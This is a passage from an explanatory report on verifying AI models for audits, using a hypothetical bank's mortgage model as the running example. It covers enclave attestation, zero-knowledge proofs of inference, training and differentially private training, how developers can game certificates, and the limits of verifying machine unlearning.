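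In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to connect the test to the model customers later use. Their enclave runs the audit, then publishes a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer asks a question, a second enclave checks that it has loaded the model with that hash and signs a statement linking the question and answer to the audited model. If the mortgage assistant ran this way, the bank could no longer write the approved model's hash in its log while using a different model to answer customers.

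The researchers tested the audit step on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on an ordinary graphics chip, and gave toxic answers at about the same rate (2.4 and 2.6 per cent). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the full version, at about 48 times the cost per token. Most of that gap comes from the enclave's lack of a graphics chip, since the same kind of processor produced only 2.04 tokens a second without an enclave. The researchers expect a version with a suitable graphics chip to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

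Secrecy on both sides makes test results hard to check. If an auditor reports that the assistant failed a secret test, the bank can't check whether the questions were fair, and if it passed, the public can't judge whether the pass means much. The auditor could publish a commitment to the questions beforehand and reveal them once the test was retired, but until then everyone else would be relying on the auditor's judgement.

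Attestation can't supply that judgement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data from the web: a trusted computer can confirm which website a weather report came from, but not that it is raining. Likewise, the three banks could use masks and enclaves correctly and show that none of them had seen another's files. Their assistant could still reproduce a customer's letter, because a model can memorise text that no outsider ever read. It could also steer older customers towards expensive loans, and an auditor looking for the training examples responsible would have to search the files of all three banks, which the banks may not show one another.

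## Proving facts about a model that stays hidden

An enclave can show an auditor which model the bank ran, but only if the auditor trusts the chip. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The bank computes it on its own machines, and anyone can check it without seeing the model. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985, and researchers can now produce them for language models with billions of weights.

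Suppose the bank wants to prove that its scoring model decides at least 95 per cent of a set of test applications correctly. According to Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, auditing normally requires a proof system with these properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the auditor accepts it.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the auditor rejects it, except with a negligible probability, however the bank cheats.
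- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the claim is true and nothing else about the model.

The label "zero-knowledge" is not always reliable. Allen and colleagues point out that people who work on blockchains often use it for any short proof, including proofs that hide nothing.

### How a short check covers a long computation

Most of a neural network's work consists of adding up products, and a method called sumcheck lets an auditor check a huge sum without redoing it. In a tiny example, the bank claims that four hidden numbers add up to 18. The numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the bank has committed to a formula that produces them when x and y are each 0 or 1:

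f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y

1. The bank adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, p(x) = 8 + 2x. The auditor checks that p(0) + p(1) = 8 + 10 = 18.
2. The auditor picks a random value for x, say 10, and computes p(10) = 28. The bank sends q(y) = 13 + 2y, which is the formula with x = 10. The auditor checks that q(0) + q(1) = 13 + 15 = 28.
3. The auditor picks a random value for y, say 7, and computes q(7) = 27. The bank opens its commitment at that single point, which shows that f(10, 7) is indeed 27.

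If the bank claimed a total of 19, it would need to send a different line in step 1, such as 9 + x. Two different lines cross at most once, so an auditor who chooses from billions of values will almost certainly pick one where they differ. The bank must then defend another false sum in step 2, and the commitment exposes it in step 3.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems also mask the numbers the bank sends, because this simple version reveals a little about the formula. For operations that don't reduce to sums and products, the bank proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. A hash of the exchange so far can replace the auditor's random choices, which lets the bank write the whole proof without the auditor.

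### From an audit to a customer's answer

A bank that wanted to certify its scoring model and then use it would go through these steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model.
2. The auditor sends test applications and the correct decision for each.
3. The bank runs the model on them and proves that the committed model reaches the required score.
4. The auditor signs the commitment.
5. For each later applicant, the bank sends its decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from her data.

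Step 5 fills a gap in the audit trail, which can't prove on its own which model gave an answer.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The bank also has to account for every intermediate value, and these values take up far more space than the weights. Proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

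The zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable has since reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 chip. At that speed, the bank could attach a proof to every answer in a conversation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on request, sampling for heavy traffic, and enclaves where people are willing to trust the hardware.

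With sampling, the bank could commit to every answer in its log, and an auditor could later pick 500 at random for the bank to prove. If the bank had used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, the auditor would have a 99.3 per cent chance of picking at least one. As with random checks of a log, sampling gives little assurance about any single conversation.

These systems generally prove statements about a rounded copy of the model, whose weights are whole numbers or have a fixed number of decimal places. The bank has to serve that copy too, because a proof about it does not strictly cover the original.

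### Proving how a model was trained

The bank may also want to prove where a model came from, for instance that it trained the assistant on a particular set of files and nothing else. This is much harder than proving that the model produced a given answer, because each training step runs the model forwards, works backwards to find the gradient and then changes the weights, and there may be thousands of steps.

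In 2023, Garg and colleagues produced early practical proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. In *zkDL* (2023), Sun, Bai and colleagues proved each update of a network with 10 million weights in under a second. Kaizen, published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier called VGG-11, but its proof doesn't grow as training continues. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), each round's proof also establishes that the previous round's proof was valid, so an auditor needs to check only the last one.

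*VeriLoRA* (2025) scaled to models with billions of weights by proving a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation, because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small addition to it. The table uses figures collected by Xia and colleagues, among others. The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| What the system proves | System | Model | Time to prove |
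|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| One token of an answer | Attestable | 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds |
| One training step | zkDL | 10 million weights | under 1 second |
| One training step | Kaizen | VGG-11 | about 15 minutes |
| One fine-tuning step | VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |

At 249 seconds a step, the bank would need about three days on one chip to prove 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. That is slow but feasible for a model it updates twice a year. Proving all of a large language model's original training is not yet feasible.

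A proof of training is more useful if other proofs can build on it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes hashes of its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send the developer any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The bank's auditor could learn how many of the files concerned borrowers over 60 without opening any of them. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it gives no protection against tampering with the data before training, so the bank could prove that it had trained correctly on falsified files.

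### Certifying private training

No number of black-box tests can establish that a model is differentially private, so a developer has to show that training followed DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer show this with a zero-knowledge proof made during training.

If the bank chose the noise itself, it could pick numbers that did little harm to accuracy, but an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it. To prevent both, the bank can commit to a secret random number, receive a second one from the auditor, and compute the noise from the two numbers.

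Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and certified ε = 0.55 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The classifier was 91 per cent accurate, and the process took about 100 hours. A newer system, *VeriDP*, proves every step separately. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. VaultGemma, Google's private language model, is about 90 times larger than the largest of these networks and processed roughly 52 billion sequences in training. Even at 0.34 seconds each, proving that many examples would take one core more than 500 years.

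For some simpler models, Bell and colleagues found a private training method that takes less computation to check than to run. It applies to convex problems, such as logistic regression, in which the error has a single lowest region. With 10,000 records, the fastest known method of this quality needs up to about a million gradient computations, ignoring constant factors, and the check needs about 10,000. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this does not yet help with the assistant.

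*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an enclave instead. Many older AI chips have no enclave, and training language models entirely inside an ordinary processor's enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long. The method therefore uses the AI chips to compute and clip the gradients, while the enclave adds the noise, updates the model and recomputes some randomly chosen steps to check the chips' work. This added 4.4 to 14.9 per cent to the training time, whereas zero-knowledge proofs can make training even small networks more than 1,000 times slower.

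Spot checks are better at catching frequent cheating than occasional cheating. If the enclave rechecks 10 per cent of steps, a developer who cheats on 50 steps has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting caught, but one who cheats on five has only a 41 per cent chance. The two kinds of processor also round numbers differently, so the enclave has to tolerate small discrepancies. It keeps a running total of these and stops training if the total gets too large.

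Ge and colleagues argue that rare cheating isn't worth the trouble for a developer who only wants a more accurate model. In their tests, 50 dishonest steps improved results by less than one point on every task but one, which gained about 2.3 points. Membership inference attacks worked no better than after honest training.

The worst case is much less reassuring. If M of T steps are dishonest and there are N records, Ge and colleagues estimate that ε can grow by a factor of about

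√(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1))

If 50 of 10,000 steps are dishonest and there are 10,000 mortgage files, a promised ε of 2 could grow by a factor of about 1,400, to 2,800. This would require the developer to use those steps to expose one particular customer, which would not make the model more accurate. An enclave certificate of this kind is therefore reasonable evidence that a bank did not add too little noise to get a better model, but a regulator should not treat the ε printed on it as a guarantee against every kind of misconduct.

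### Certified at 99 per cent, right 30 per cent of the time

A correct proof of how a model performs on audit data can also mislead about how it performs on other data. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer could certify a model as over 99 per cent accurate on the auditor's test data even though it scored under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. In their fairness tests, models that showed almost no gap between men and women in the audit treated them almost as differently as possible afterwards.

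The cryptography worked correctly each time. But the proof covered one fixed set of test cases, and a developer who knows those cases in advance can prepare a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. Knowing only some of the cases was enough. A proof of training would not have helped, because the developer had trained the model as stated. Statistical tests comparing the training data with the test data did not detect the problem either. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, simple models that sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, but early experiments with neural networks suggested the same.

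Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their designers suggested. The other three were not vulnerable, and two of them check the model continuously on real customers' requests.

### Fixing the model before choosing the test

The remedy is to make the developer commit to its model before the auditor draws the test cases. The developer then proves its score on those cases. If it substitutes a model that suits the test, the new model won't match the commitment. Luck and colleagues proved that this order, combined with any sound proof system, makes the certificate hold for new cases from the same source, within a margin that depends on the size of the test.

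The margin comes from ordinary sampling statistics. Suppose the bank claims that its model is wrong in at most a share t of cases. The auditor tests it on n fresh cases and passes it if the measured error is no more than t + δ. The chance of failing a model that meets the claim, or of passing one whose true error is above t + 2δ, is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

For a claimed error rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the pass mark is 7 per cent. A model wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases will pass and one wrong in more than 9 per cent will fail, each with a chance of a wrong result below one in a thousand. A model with a 7 per cent error rate could pass or fail. Halving δ to 0.01 takes 40,000 cases for the same chance of a wrong result.

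Tests that large are needed only for fine distinctions. A hundred fresh cases would be enough to expose the model that was right less than 30 per cent of the time, because its chance of getting 90 of them right is practically zero. An auditor with little money could therefore rule out gross deception.

Existing schemes can easily require the commitment to come before the choice of test data. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published proofs of accuracy for decision trees but did not specify how the auditor should choose the test data, and suggested that it could be public. Luck and colleagues note that the same proofs become secure if the auditor draws fresh data after the commitment.

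*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into a system for language models. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a kind of text or how far its results differ between two groups. The developer then commits to the finished model, and the auditor chooses the passages only after that. The proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of training. For a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. At that rate, a test with 10,000 passages would take one chip about 15 days, although the bank could divide the work among many chips. These times leave out some parts of a complete proof, so a real audit would take longer.

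The developer normally sees the test cases while making the proof, so the auditor can't reuse them for the next version of the model. Luck and colleagues suggest that the auditor could collect new cases each time, keep the cases hidden with secure multi-party computation, or test the model continuously on customers' requests. Collecting new cases is a recurring expense, hiding the cases would make proofs even slower, and continuous testing would need customers' cooperation.

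For a mortgage lender, the harder part is finding out the correct answers. It may take years to learn whether a borrower repays, so a test of accuracy on this month's applications would have to rely on the judgement of human underwriters. An auditor can test some other properties without knowing the correct answers, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, using only new applications. The auditor can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in age, and the bank can prove that the committed model produced both decisions.

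The auditor also has to choose the right population. If customers near retirement make up 2 per cent of the test cases, errors on half of them add only one percentage point to the overall error, and the model could still pass. To certify the model for those customers, the auditor needs a separate sample of them. A certificate also becomes less informative as the bank's customers change. A model certified on applications from a year of low interest rates may do much worse when rates rise, and no proof about the old applications would reveal that.

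Another weakness, mainly of small tests, is that a bank can keep submitting bad models until one passes by luck. With only 100 fresh cases and the same 7 per cent pass mark, a model that is wrong 12 per cent of the time would pass about one time in 13. A bank that submitted ten such models would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should use a larger test, keep a public count of failed attempts, or demand a stricter pass mark after each failure.

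### Why privacy certificates are harder to repair

Fresh test data can't fix a privacy certificate in the same way, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. The proof has to cover the training data, which the developer chooses.

Confidential-DPproof shows that the developer applied DP-SGD correctly to the records it committed to. But ε applies to a single record, so the certificate can be correct and still greatly overstate the protection of a customer with many records. Luck and colleagues found Confidential-DPproof vulnerable for this kind of reason, and the developer could exploit the vulnerability without knowing anything about an audit dataset.

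They suggest having each person sign their record with a separate key. The developer would then prove, without revealing the records, that each one carries a different person's signature. They leave the design and its security proof to future work. For a bank, somebody independent would also have to confirm that the keys belonged to real customers, since the bank could generate as many keys as it liked. Old mortgage files carry no such signatures, so the method would suit future data much better.

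### What a model's weights cannot show about its data

A borrower may want to know whether the bank trained its model on her file, or whether it has removed the file's influence after she asked it to. Researchers call this removal machine unlearning. The obvious method is to retrain the model without the file, but this is expensive, so many developers would rather adjust the existing weights until they resemble those of a retrained model.

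*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a resemblance proves nothing, because different datasets can lead to the same model. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. For a single weight, two files with gradients of 2 and 6 average 4, as do two with gradients of 3 and 5. The weight changes by the same amount either way, so nobody can tell from the new weight which pair the bank used.

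A training log cannot fully prove that a developer never used a particular file. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the batches of data it used, and an auditor repeats some of the training steps to check that the results match. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the auditor has to allow small errors. Thudi and colleagues found that a dishonest developer could exploit this allowance to present a false log that lists other files in place of the one it claimed never to have used. They concluded that a developer can only show that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, and that showing this requires outside scrutiny of the procedure itself.

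Later researchers questioned how serious the threat is in practice. Baluta and colleagues proved that existing forging methods can't reproduce a step exactly, so an auditor with the original hardware and software could reject any discrepancy. That equipment is often unavailable, so Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the normal variation between repeated computations. They found that the errors left by known forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. However, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports that forged logs can pass under practical tolerances, such as 0.001. Much of the disagreement is about how strict an auditor can be, and Suliman and colleagues make a good case for measuring the normal variation before setting the limit.

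*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows mathematically that for broad classes of models, the data points that could stand in for a given record are vanishingly rare, so a forger would have to use strange-looking data that an auditor might notice. Rarity alone doesn't make forgery impossible, though, because a forger searches for such points deliberately instead of drawing records at random. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known forging methods to a zero-knowledge proof of unlearning.

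All these replies depend on the auditor having evidence about the training. An auditor with only the finished weights is in the same position as in 2021. According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), no method of verifying unlearning is yet both accurate and widely applicable, and most still infer unlearning from the model's outputs.

If the bank had committed to its data before training, that would help the borrower more than any analysis of the weights afterwards. If the bank had published the root of a Merkle tree of its training files and later proved that it had trained on exactly those files, it could not easily produce a different list when she complained. Even then, her details might have reached the model through her husband's file, or through the general text that another company used to train the original model.

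### Three questions to ask of a certificate

A regulator who receives a certificate from the bank should ask three separate questions: did the bank carry out the computation as stated, what data did it use, and does the certified property hold when customers use the model? An accuracy test on fresh data can answer the last question even if the bank doesn't disclose where the model came from. A model can also make poor decisions despite a valid proof that the bank trained it as stated.

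Suppose the bank's certificate gives ε = 2 for training and an error rate of at most 9 per cent. To assess the value of ε, the regulator should ask who confirmed that each record belonged to a different customer. For the error rate, whether the bank committed to the model before the auditor drew the test cases matters more than the details of the cryptography. The refused borrower could use the bank's proof to confirm that the certified model had decided her application, but that decision could still be one of the model's errors.
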